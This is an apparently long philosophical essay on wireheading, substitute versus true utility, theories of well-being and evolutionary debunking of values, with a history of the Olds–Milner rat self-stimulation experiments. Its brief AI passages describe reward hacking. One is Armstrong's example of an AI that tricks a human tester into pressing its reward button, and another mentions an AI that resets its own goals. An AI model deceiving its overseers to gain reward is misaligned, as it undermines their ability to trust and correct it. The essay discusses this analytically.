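Status and sex might still be counterfeit fitness, even if they are not counterfeit pleasure. A commenter called brazil84 took this view to its conclusion, writing that nearly everyone is already a wirehead because people drink diet soda, eat junk food and have sex with birth control. He had read that a man could hire a surrogate mother in India for $10,000, and asked why he was not spending all his money on fathering children this way. He guessed that he was too much of a wirehead. Heinisch replied that brazil84 was a wirehead if he considered fitness his true utility function.

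Tyler used pornography as an example of counterfeit utility. Ghatanathoah replied that if we picture natural selection as an agent that wants people to reproduce, pornography cheats that agent but not the viewer, who has a different utility function and does not care what selection "wants".

Ghatanathoah was adapting a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had said that an AI accused of wireheading is doing exactly what its programmers built it to do, and that only their intentions make this look like a failure. Ghatanathoah replaced the AI with human beings and the programmers with natural selection. The reply is even stronger in the human case because natural selection, unlike programmers, has no intentions to frustrate, so the couple aren't cheating anyone when they use contraception.

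Yudkowsky thought that humans do sometimes wirehead, when a part of a person that values simple pleasure wins at the expense of parts that care about the outside world. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he remarked that an organism with a built-in concept of inclusive fitness would not invent condoms or cookies. People invented both, which is good evidence that they pursue something other than inclusive fitness.

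The same behaviour can succeed by one standard and fail by another. *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this with an AI that gets its reward only when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. If the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers wanted to satisfy and send away, the AI did what they hoped for, although the trick would otherwise look like a clear case of wireheading. Armstrong concluded that behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to a goal. Similarly, sex fails to achieve the goal of a couple who are trying for a baby without knowing that one of them is infertile, but achieves the goal of the couple using contraceptives.

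The psychologists Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, draw a similar distinction for reasoning, between what is best for genes and what is best for the person who carries them. In one of their examples, food appears on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent. An animal that always goes left finds it 70 per cent of the time. One that goes left on a random 70 per cent of occasions finds it only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time, yet rats and people tend to do something like this. It could have been a good strategy among competitors, since an animal that sometimes tries the right avoids the crowd on the left, but a person alone in a laboratory gets less by using it.

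Stanovich and West propose that fast, automatic thinking closely follows the interests of genes, while slow, deliberate thinking serves the whole person, sometimes at the expense of fitness. Their evidence is indirect. In one logic puzzle, 17 of 214 people gave the textbook answer, and they averaged 1,270 on the SAT, an American college entrance test, compared with 1,187 for the others. This suggests that people with more analytic ability are better at overriding a natural first answer, but nobody doing the puzzle had to choose between personal goals and having children. Many of the goals that deliberate thinking serves, including sex and rank, also come from evolved drives. Stanovich and West add that the two sets of interests agree in the vast majority of everyday situations, such as walking around a table without bumping into it.

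Fitness can still be the right standard for a mechanism. A doctor judges a heart by how well it pumps, and an evolutionary psychologist can judge the appetite for sugar by how well it fed people's ancestors. It doesn't follow that people exist to do what their mechanisms evolved to do.

Tyler replied that even if we ignore natural selection and go by what people say they want, pornography imitates finding a mate without leading to one. Ghatanathoah answered that people want a mate and also like looking at naked people, so pornography satisfies one real desire and leaves the other unmet. Tyler objected that one could defend any example this way. By that reasoning, people who watch *Friends* would be learning about social life rather than settling for a fake one, and owners of cute dogs would be satisfying a desire to love rather than making do with a pretend baby.

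He was right that this defence is too easy. For almost any substitute, someone could find a desire it satisfies. Whether the viewer of *Friends* is missing something depends on what she wants from other people and how much it matters, so we need a standard that applies to her rather than to her genes.

### Five possible standards

The philosophy of well-being is the natural place to look for true utility, since it studies what is good for a person in itself and not as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Desire theories differ over whether to count the desires people have or those they would have if they knew more. Counting these two versions separately and adding fitness gives five candidates.

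Of the five, fitness has the weakest claim to being the true utility. A man who spent everything he had on surrogate mothers would have extremely high fitness, but he might be poor, lonely and miserable.

On the *hedonist* view, only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad, so status is worth only as much as a person enjoys it. Hedonists also have to say that false admiration is as good as real admiration as long as it feels the same, so a speaker whose audience is secretly laughing at him loses nothing unless he finds out.

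On the simplest *desire* theory, people do well when what they want happens, whether or not they feel anything. The speaker wanted admiration and did not get it, so he has done badly, however happy he is. Someone can also do well on this theory without being happy. *Are wireheads happy?* describes a hypothetical person who pays a black-market surgeon to implant an electrode and ends up no happier, but desperate to keep the current on. While it is on, he gets what he most wants but does not enjoy it.

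According to *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter in a handbook on well-being, early welfare economists thought that ultimate value lay in states of mind, and used people's desires as an indirect measure of it. Later economists dropped the states of mind and began to treat the satisfaction of preferences, which had been a substitute measure, as well-being itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Whether this change was progress or a mistake depends on which theory of well-being is true.

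Present desires are also unstable, like those of the smoker who plans not to smoke and then lights up. People can even do things they never want to do. Armstrong wrote that he was mildly addicted to the news and had done things he didn't want to do at any point, whether before, during or after. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories should take into account a desire's average strength and how long a person has held it. For example, a man at a party might badly want, for ten minutes, to be the most admired person in the room, when he has wanted for ten years to be a good father. On this view, his desire to be admired counts for little. This approach would deal with passing urges better than with addiction, because a craving can also last for years.

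A harder problem is that people could change their desires instead of satisfying them. If an ambitious clerk could take a pill that replaced his wish for promotion with an equally strong wish to remain a clerk, he would have everything he wanted. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality, because the theory seems to imply that the clerk should not care whether he gets the promotion or the pill. Yu thinks that appealing to hidden desires can save the theory. Perhaps the clerk also has an unspoken desire to remain someone with ambitions, which the pill would frustrate.

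*Informed-desire* theories count what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, defends this approach against several prominent critics who think preference-based theories cannot give a plausible account of welfare. On this approach, the desire for sex clearly counts for the couple with contraceptives, because they know they will not conceive and would still want sex after reading everything biologists have written about the origin of their desire. The case of the woman who was disappointed by her promotion is less clear. If she had known that it would not make her happier, she might still have wanted it for the work or the respect, or she might have gone home earlier.

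It is hard to say which information should count. A vivid film about slaughterhouses may put a man off sausages, and one about childbirth may put him off sex for a week, without correcting any mistake. Ghatanathoah suggested using the desires that a person accepts as his own, which psychologists call ego-syntonic, rather than those that feel alien to him. A heroin addict who cries while injecting himself clearly has a desire that feels alien to him. But Ghatanathoah admitted that people sometimes adopt foolish ideals without much thought, and that an unwelcome desire may then protect them from those ideals.

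According to *objective list* theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Status could then be a substitute for achievement, since good work often wins applause but bad work sometimes does too. Even a fully informed person could want the wrong things. The list is hard to justify, especially to someone who does not want what is on it.

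The same two things change their standing from one theory to another:

| Standard | Status | Sex with an attractive partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness** | Substitute, and a weak one | Substitute, now often without children |
| **Pleasure** | Substitute, worth as much as the person enjoys it | Substitute, but usually close to the pleasure itself |
| **Present desires** | True, if the person wants it as an end and the respect is real | True, if the person wants it as an end |
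| **Informed desires** | True, if the desire would survive knowing what rank is like | True for the couple with contraceptives |
| **Objective goods** | Usually a substitute for achievement | Substitute for love, or true if the list includes sexual pleasure |

Apart from fitness, these are all standards of what is good *for a person*, which is not always what the person is trying to achieve. Barrett (2025) proposes that something is good for me when I desire it for my own sake. The woman who hopes her friend will recover wants this for his sake, so on Barrett's proposal his recovery is not in itself a benefit to her. But a utility function that fully described what she wants would have to include it. "True utility" can therefore mean either an agent's welfare or an agent's aims, and the two differ whenever people care about somebody else. Pearce's remark about friends is persuasive partly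 because it moves from welfare to aims without distinguishing them. Even if friends were good for us only through the pleasure they give, it would not follow that pleasure is all we want from them.

### The utility function that nobody can fail

It would be convenient if we could skip these theories and read people's true utility off their behaviour. When a commenter doubted that human beings have utility functions, Heinisch replied that their preferences are often orderly enough to describe with partial ones. If all else fails, she added with a winking face, we can always use this one:

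*utility of a state of the world at a given time = 1 if the agent actually brought it about, otherwise 0*

By this rule, a smoker who lights a cigarette scores 1. He would also have scored 1 if he had thrown the packet away. Stan scores 1 for having his family killed, and a waiter who drops a tray scores 1 for the broken glasses. Since everyone always gets the highest possible score, nobody can have a high substitute score and low true utility. The distinction between true and substitute utility disappears, and so does wireheading in Heinisch's sense. The rule also cannot help anyone decide what to do, because we can only assign scores after the agent has acted.

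Economists normally also require preferences to be consistent, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. This makes the exercise less trivial, because people can violate the condition. But even consistent choices do not show which standard is the true one. Suppose that a woman always chooses a certain drug over dinner. She may love the drug, crave it without enjoying it, or falsely believe that it is curing an illness. Her choices are the same in each case. She does well by the standard of pleasure only if she enjoys the drug, and she probably does badly by the standard of informed desires if she takes it because of the false belief. To tell these cases apart, we need to know about her feelings and beliefs as well as her choices.

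Asking her would help but would not settle the matter. Another commenter, Dan Armak, asked Heinisch what makes a utility function "true", and whether he could avoid being a wirehead by signing a statement that his true utility function favoured having electrodes in his brain. If present desires are the standard, a sincere statement would be good evidence. But Stan would have signed a similar statement about happiness and been wrong.

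### Pain that signals nothing

Pearce's objection to the word "counterfeit" is stronger than the argument he built with the word. Damaged nerves can cause neuropathic pain, such as a burning feeling in a foot that nothing is hurting. The pain gives no useful information, yet nobody would call it fake or think it any less bad than the pain of a real burn. Pearce thought it was in some ways worse. He therefore asked why bliss that signals nothing should be any less good.

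A pain can be a false alarm and still hurt just as much, and by the same reasoning a drug can produce real pleasure even when the person taking it hasn't succeeded at anything. Anyone who thinks that pleasure matters only as a sign of something else should find this argument hard to answer. Pearce therefore preferred a more neutral term, and "substitute" is closer to what he asked for.

His comparison does not show that such bliss is all a person could want. A man with chest pain is relieved when his doctor tells him his heart is healthy. The pain is as bad as before, but he also cared about his heart, which is healthier than he feared. Similarly, a man who feels blissful because he thinks his friends are safe would be horrified to learn that they are dead. His pleasure was real, but he also cared about his friends.

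The word "counterfeit" suits some pleasures better than others. A forged banknote passes for something it is not, and so does flattery, which pleases the person flattered only because he takes it for admiration. The pleasure of a warm bath does not depend on such a belief. If a drug produced the same feeling, the person who took it would not have to be deceived about anything.

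## Does an evolutionary origin undermine a value?

Pearce's claim that evolved goods are counterfeit fails as an argument about what people want, because the cause of a desire is different from what the desire is for. But evolution might still give people reason to doubt that what they want is worth having. If natural selection would have made high rank seem worth having whether or not it is, then that impression is no evidence of its worth, and someone who learns this may have to stop trusting the impression.

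Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. It looks like the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who had a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease explains his views on alienation. Even if it does, those views could be correct, and a critic would have to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave for them.

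Origins do sometimes matter, though. If a man decides by tossing a coin that his train leaves at nine, he may be right, but once he remembers the coin he has no reason to think so. Kahane calls such a process *off track*, meaning that it does not track the truth. Every belief has causes, so having a cause is not a defect. A belief is undermined when its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true and nothing else supports it. The man with the coin has no other support for his belief, whereas Marx offered arguments that other people can check.

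### Applying the argument to status

Kahane reduces debunking arguments to two premises and a conclusion. For the belief that high status is good in itself, they would be:

1. *Causal premise:* natural selection explains why people believe that high status is good in itself.
2. *Epistemic premise:* natural selection is an off-track process where value is concerned.
3. *Conclusion:* people are not justified in believing that high status is good in itself.

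The causal premise is a strong claim, because natural selection has to explain the belief so completely that it leaves no room for anything that would have led people to the truth. It is not enough for selection to appear somewhere in the belief's history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that does not count against the theory of relativity.

The evidence that people evolved to want status is modest, but Kahane thinks the details of the evolutionary story matter less than one might expect. If the disposition spread by chance rather than because it helped people reproduce, its origin would be even more random. But the argument does need some strong inborn disposition. If children come to value rank only because it gets them other things, natural selection doesn't explain why they value it. A similar argument might still work with Mill's association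 in place of natural selection, since association also makes misers love money, and few people would trust it to show them what is good in itself.

Beliefs about final value are especially vulnerable to this kind of argument. Someone who thinks status is good because it brings influence can point to the influence, but someone who thinks it is good in itself usually has only the impression that it is. Kahane observes that we eventually run out of reasons and have only intuition left, so an argument that discredits the intuition may leave the belief with no support. A defender of status could look for a new argument, perhaps that admiration is the fitting response to merit. But people normally look for further support for a claim because they already have some reason to think it is true, and here the argument has removed that reason.

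The epistemic premise also assumes that there are truths about value independent of what people care about. Kahane calls this assumption *objectivism*, and people who use these arguments often overlook it. Without such truths, there is nothing that natural selection failed to track, so the argument does not apply if status is valuable because people value it. Kahane points out the odd consequence that someone could lose her justification for valuing status just by changing her mind about the nature of value in general.

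### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street turned the same considerations against objectivism itself. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) attacks what she calls *realism*, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our desires, approvals and other evaluative attitudes.

Street first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that their children's survival matters and that a favour deserves a favour in return. People could have thought the opposite, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. The influence is indirect. Selection gave our ancestors basic tendencies, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it or backed it in the group's hierarchy, and culture and reflection built on these. If we had evolved like lions, among which a male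 often kills cubs that are not his own and the mother soon mates with him, our considered opinions about killing infants would probably be different. She admits that this history is partly speculative and makes her argument conditional on its being roughly right.

The realist has to say whether natural selection had anything to do with the independent truths about value. If it didn't, Street says, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive only by luck, and most of our beliefs about value would probably be wrong.

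A realist may answer that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that reflection only tests some values against others. A man who wonders whether rank is worth having might compare it with friendship, comfort and his children's welfare. If selection distorted his opinion of rank, it presumably distorted his opinion of those as well.

The realist may instead hold that selection did lead people towards the truth, because our ancestors did better when they could recognise what was valuable. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, that certain values spread because they made people act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. An ancestor who sought rank may have gained food and mates, and so had more children, whether or not rank was good in itself.

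Facts about the world around us are different, because we have to mention the cliff to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that one was ahead. Selection may likewise have made people good at noticing who outranks whom, since a man who misjudged this could get hurt. But that doesn't mean selection made them good at judging whether rank is worth having.

The simpler hypothesis also explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and many of us now think that this is a mistake. A realist who agrees cannot say that the tendency evolved because it was correct. The realist also cannot explain why nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream, except by insisting that it isn't one.

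### Value from the valuer's standpoint

Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. On her view, nothing was valuable until living creatures began to value things, and what is valuable depends in some way on what they value. This would explain why our values overlap with the ones that selection would favour, since selection supplied many of the attitudes on which value depends.

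A person can still want things that are not valuable. Street gives an example of a theory that allows for such mistakes, though she does not defend it in detail. It holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has it would survive *reflective equilibrium*, the state she would reach by testing her evaluative judgements against each other until they fitted together. For example, a surgeon who wants to be the most admired doctor in her hospital may still endorse that desire after thinking about where it came from, how it affects her patients and what else she cares about. In that case, status is a real value for her. If the desire turns out to conflict with things that matter more to her, she was wrong to think that she had a reason to pursue status.

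A drawback of such a view is that the starting point could have been different. Street cites the philosopher David Lewis, who accepted that if people had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, there would be a good sense in which they were right to call those things values. A realist will think such people would be missing something, but Street can say so only by our standards.

The dilemma does not apply to informed-desire theories of well-being. Street classes one of them, Peter Railton's, as antirealist because it holds that a person's good changes when her attitudes do. So the origin of the desire for status is no objection to the view that informed desires are the standard of true utility, but it is a problem for an objective list theory that includes status.

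### How realists reply

David Enoch argued in 2010 that beliefs about value could match the truth without either one producing the other, because a third factor might explain both. Two clocks can show the same time because a watchmaker set them both. Suppose survival is generally good. Selection favoured values that helped people survive, so it favoured values that promote something good. Many of our beliefs about value would then be right, even though our ancestors never perceived any independent truths.

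An obvious objection is that this assumes survival is good, which is the sort of belief selection would give us whether or not it was true. Realists can answer that every faculty has this problem. Any way of checking our eyesight, for example, relies on perception at some point.

Even if the reply works in general, it does little to support the value of status. If survival is good, status was good for our ancestors as a means, insofar as it kept them alive, but that doesn't make it good in itself. The evidence also links men's status more clearly to the number of their children than to those children's survival, so a realist might have to assume that having more descendants is good too.

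In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that the realist can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about how anyone could know normative truths.

A different reply is that the debunking argument would cast doubt on all our beliefs, not just our values. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* summarizes the challenge as the claim that you believe what you do just because you evolved to, and so you are not justified in believing it. Vavova objects that if people must show that their evolved faculties are reliable without relying on them, nobody can do this for sight or memory either, and the argument leads to doubt about everything. She adds that if the debunker instead claims to have positive evidence that our values are mistaken,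 he has to compare them with what is really valuable, but he has asked us to set aside everything we believe about that.

Street would answer that perception is different because science can explain why seeing cliffs accurately was useful. That is a good answer if we can rely on science, which itself depends on perception, in giving it. The realist will then ask why we cannot rely on some of our values in the same way.

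Vavova's objection has less force against someone who doubts only the value of status, because she can keep her other values and compare status with them. She may notice that people rarely value a friendship less because others have friends too, whereas high rank loses its appeal if everyone has it. This could be evidence against the belief that rank is good in itself, or at least a reason to examine that belief more carefully.

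Other philosophers defend values by pointing to companions in guilt, which are beliefs that seem just as vulnerable to the same argument but that we are unwilling to give up. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) states the objection that an argument disproving realism about reasons for action would also disprove realism about reasons for belief. It is hard to accept that whether a footprint is evidence of a bear depends on anyone's attitudes. Street suspects that her dilemma extends to reasons for belief, so she does not consider this result absurd.

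The debunker's own principle, that beliefs with off-track origins lose their justification, may be in the same position. It is an abstract claim, and it is hard to see what process would have led people to believe it only if it were true. Mathematics is another parallel case. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* suggests that people may hold some ethical beliefs because they recognise good reasons for them. It compares a purely causal explanation of such beliefs with one of competent mathematics, since both would leave out what matters.

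These comparisons support some values more than others. A mathematician can prove her theorem to a colleague who doubted it, but nobody has a comparable proof that being admired is good in itself, and many people who have thought about it carefully deny that it is.

### Can benevolence survive without status?

Several philosophers have tried to use debunking against some values and not others. The best-known case concerns a conflict that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not resolve, between pursuing one's own greatest good and pursuing everyone's, which seemed equally reasonable to him. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution settles the conflict in favour of impartiality. In their view, selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why people believe that one individual's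 good matters no more than another's. They attribute that belief to reason. Reasoning is useful for survival in general, so selection could have favoured it even if this particular conclusion brought nobody any advantage.

Kahane had already doubted that impartial concern could so easily avoid evolutionary debunking. He imagines a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his back garden. A critic tells him that his garden is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting some of it is pointless, so is counting all of it. Similarly, if its evolutionary origin discredits our concern for our relatives, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that impartial benevolence is an independent insight and not an extension of family feeling, though it is hard to show that people would have had this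 insight without that feeling.

A further problem, which Kahane (2014) discusses at length in *Evolution and Impartiality*, is that impartial benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. If two equally qualified people want the same promotion, the principle implies that neither one's good matters more, but it doesn't settle whether either of them would gain anything by having a higher rank. Our beliefs about that are easy targets for debunking.

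De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledged the difficulty but answered that if no theory of well-being is safe from debunking, none has an advantage over the others in this respect. Kahane compares this position to that of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that they were all brainwashed. They should not simply resume their disagreement, because none of them now has any reason to think their leader is great at all.

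In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with the article it discusses, Crisp (2025) questions the contrast between self-interest and benevolence. Evolution favours some concern for oneself and some for one's family, so it explains pure egoism no better than it explains pure impartiality. An egoist can also point out that we don't doubt that 7 + 5 = 12 just because arithmetic was useful to our ancestors.

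Even so, Crisp now leans towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side. In 2006 he defended something like Sidgwick's view that self-interest and benevolence both have a claim on us. He now compares an imaginary planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason with one whose inhabitants give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves, and he finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. Egoism also depends on the idea of a self that lasts through time, and Crisp has become more sympathetic to the Buddhist view that there is no such self.

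His comparison applies to status. If two colleagues swapped ranks and everything else stayed the same, including how much the higher-ranked one enjoyed his position, an impartial observer would see no gain or loss. So even if some high rank is good, the special importance of *my* having it looks hard to defend in Crisp's terms. He is cautious about such conclusions, however. He thinks that when equally competent philosophers keep disagreeing, the rational response is to suspend judgement, even though one's own position still seems true.

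### Is pleasure an exception?

Hedonists have their own selective argument. They say that people know pleasure is good because they experience it, but believe status is good only because evolution or society led them to. Kahane mentions that Crisp once suggested something similar about accomplishment, that people value it apart from the pleasure it gives only because early societies that valued it did better than others. One could easily say the same about status.

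But pleasure and pain are also products of selection. As Street points out, an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have poor prospects. Kahane thinks that if evolution explains any of our beliefs about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad. That explanation is simpler and better supported than any evolutionary explanation of the desire for status.

Street also denies that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. She considers two definitions of pain. If pain is just a certain kind of sensation, a person can have it without minding it. After taking some drugs or having certain operations, patients sometimes report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a new drug made a patient enjoy the sensation, it would be strange to insist that he still had a reason to get rid of it. If pain is instead defined as a sensation that the person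 having it dislikes and wants to stop, then it is always bad, but its badness depends on the dislike, which is an attitude. She thinks a parallel argument applies to pleasure.

A hedonist can accept the second definition without giving up much. The dislike is part of the experience of pain, not an opinion about it. A man who believes he deserves his toothache still suffers from it. If realism requires only that value be independent of people's beliefs and judgements, then the badness of his toothache can be a realist fact. Street defines realism more strictly, so this part of the disagreement is largely about what "realism" means.

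The question of evidence is harder, and the hedonist's best reply is that selection explains what hurts and what pleases people, but not why pain is bad or pleasure is good. If selection had made sugar taste disgusting, it would still have been good to taste something pleasant. On this account, people discover that pleasure is good whenever they feel it. They can't discover that status is good in the same way, because being at the top of a hierarchy is not a feeling. Examining the pleasure of being admired tells them at most that the pleasure is good.

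This difference is real, but it does not completely exempt pleasure from the evolutionary argument. Someone in agony knows directly how it feels, but she makes a further judgement when she concludes that the feeling gives her a reason to end it. A creature that selection had shaped to avoid injury would find that judgement irresistible whether or not it was true. The hedonist may reply that the feeling of agony cannot be separated from its badness. Philosophers disagree about this, and the evolutionary explanation does not help either side.

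Even if pleasure were completely exempt from evolutionary debunking, that would establish only that pleasure is good. Hedonists say that nothing else is good, so they would still have to rule out friendship, knowledge and rank. Debunking can at most remove people's reasons for believing that these things are good, without showing that they are not.

### Belief, value and desire

People often respond to an evolutionary explanation of their desire for status as if it showed three things at once: that they aren't justified in believing status is good, that it isn't good, and that they should stop wanting it. These are separate conclusions, and arguments from evolutionary origin differ in which of them they can establish.

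| Argument | The belief that status is good in itself loses its justification | Status is not good in itself | A person has a reason to stop wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kahane's schema** | Yes, if objectivism is true and nothing else supports the belief | No | Only if the desire depends on the belief |
| **Street's dilemma** | Only for someone who remains a realist | No, since it can be good for those who would endorse it | Only if the desire conflicts with what the person cares about on reflection |
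| **Impartial benevolence** | Not by itself | No | Sometimes, if other people lose more by it |
| **Hedonism** | Yes, because the belief is false | Yes | Only if status costs more pleasure than it brings |

Hedonism implies that status is not good in itself, whatever the origin of the desire for it. Debunking arguments do not show this, just as choosing a belief about a train's departure time by coin toss does not show that the train leaves at some other time.

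It is also uncertain whether people have a reason to stop wanting something if their belief that it is worth wanting is unjustified. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it irrational that people tend to care more about future pain than about past pain, although this tendency has an obvious evolutionary explanation. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Parfit says that such an explanation is neutral, except that it prevents us from arguing that an attitude must be justified because everybody has it. So that people in every culture want respect is not a sign that respect is worth wanting. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because an evolutionary explanation can also remove the justification for believing that the attitude is reasonable.

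But many desires do not depend on such a belief. A woman can love chess without thinking chess is good in itself, and she would have no reason to give it up if someone explained why she loves it. The couple who use contraception likewise want sex without holding any theory about its value. Kahane mentions the tension people may feel between admiring someone's beauty and knowing the response evolved to pick out healthy and fertile mates. He suggests this unease could be the after-effect of a bad argument they have already rejected.

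The explanation matters more to someone who makes sacrifices because of the belief. Suppose a man sees little of his children for ten years because he thinks a high position is important in itself, apart from the money and pleasure it brings. If he learns that he would think so whether or not it was true, he may still want the position, but he can no longer use its supposed importance to justify what he gave up. His belief that his children matter has an even better evolutionary explanation. If he takes objectivism for granted and distrusts every belief that selection would have given him whether or not it was true, he can't use that belief as a justification either. If he instead asks which of the two he would still care about after thinking it over, the explanation of his ambition is only one thing to consider.

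## Wireheading as the exploitation of a gap

People can fall short of any standard they accept for their own success and still feel that they are doing well. *Wireheading* is an extreme form of this, and the term goes back to a chance discovery about rats.

In 1953, the psychologist James Olds and a graduate student, Peter Milner, set out to stimulate part of the midbrain in rats at McGill University. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds was new to brain surgery and placed his first electrode much too far forward. He noticed that if he switched on the current while the rat was in one corner of a table, the rat kept returning to that corner. When he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. Milner then built a box with a bar that rats could press to stimulate themselves.

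In the popular version of the story, the electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a region near the front of the brain that responds to food and drugs, and the rats pressed the lever until they starved to death. Heinisch repeats this version. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a similar one in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), where he writes that the stimulation displaced all the rat's interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death.

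The original experiment differs on both points. Olds and Milner (1954) name the septal area, which lies just above the hypothalamus, in the title of their paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The accumbens result came two years later, according to NeuWrite West's science blog post *Olds & Milner, 1954*. The rats also had no time to starve, because on two consecutive days the lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for half an hour.

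The rats did sleep. In a 1956 article that HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints, Olds describes the first rat in the box, which pressed the lever about every five seconds. When he turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The starvation story may come from another test in the same article, in which a rat strongly preferred brain stimulation to food but only missed a meal and did not starve. Olds left the rat without food for 24 hours and then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway along the right arm it received a shock to the brain. The rat learned to run to that point and always stopped there without reaching the food.

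How long the rats kept stimulating themselves depended on where the electrode was. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. The popular story of the tireless rat fits these animals, but the original discovery involved a septal electrode. A rat with an electrode there pressed 1,000 times when it had only an hour, and still only 1,000 times when it had 24 hours.

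In later experiments, some rats did starve themselves under special conditions. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) offered rats food and stimulation at the same time, for a limited period each day. All the rats with septal electrodes kept their weight, as did four of the ten with hypothalamic electrodes. The other six largely ignored the food. Rats with unlimited access to stimulation may behave differently. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat stimulate itself around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and gave no sign of stopping. It must have taken breaks to drink, though, since no rat can live for 20 days without water.

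### Electrodes in people

The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients at Tulane University. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who could stimulate themselves and concludes that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. He most often used the button that stimulated the septal region. It made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach one and often felt impatient and anxious.

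Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* tells the story of Heath's most notorious patient, a 24-year-old man known as B-19. Moan and Heath (1972) report in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that septal stimulation gave him pleasure, euphoria and confidence, and that they used these feelings to arouse him heterosexually. He had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly with suicidal depression, so his euphoria is a poor guide to how a healthy person would respond. A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) mentions violent patients who reported only mild pleasure from electrodes in reward areas and did not press frantically as the rats had.

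The human evidence is limited and comes entirely from people who were ill, but it fits Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. Olds could measure how often a rat pressed a lever, but not how much it enjoyed the result. Norgren explains that psychologists of the time equated reinforcement with reward, and reward with pleasure, so a brain area that rats would work to stimulate soon became known as a "pleasure centre".

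### Heinisch's definition

Heinisch asked what the rat at the lever has in common with a heroin user, a person in an experience machine and an AI that resets its own goals. She defines an agent as *wireheaded* if it systematically exploits some discrepancy between its true utility, calculated with respect to reality, and its substitute utility, calculated with respect to its model of reality. The agent *wireheads itself* if it "(deliberately) creates or searches for such discrepancies".

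Part of the discrepancy can come from a poor measure and part from a false model. One can separate the two by asking how well the agent would be doing if everything it believed were true:

*substitute score − true utility = (substitute score − true utility if the model were correct) + (true utility if the model were correct − true utility)*

Suppose that a manager cares about how many of his colleagues respect him, and that he keeps track by counting compliments. This month he has received 12. He believes that 8 colleagues respect him, but only 3 do. The total gap is 12 − 3 = 9. Of this, 4 arises because compliments are a poor measure of respect, and 5 because he is wrong about his colleagues. (The subtraction makes sense only if the two scores share a scale. More generally, what matters is whether the substitute makes the agent prefer the wrong action.)

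Wireheading requires an agent to exploit a discrepancy systematically. Heinisch doesn't define "systematically" or "exploits", but in their ordinary senses both words exclude many cases. If the manager once mistakes a sarcastic remark for praise and enjoys it, that isn't systematic. If a brain injury makes a woman euphoric whatever she does, her feelings no longer match her situation, but she isn't exploiting the discrepancy, because it doesn't explain her behaviour. The manager does systematically exploit the discrepancy if he regularly has lunch with flatterers because their compliments feel good, even if he doesn't realise that they are flattering him.

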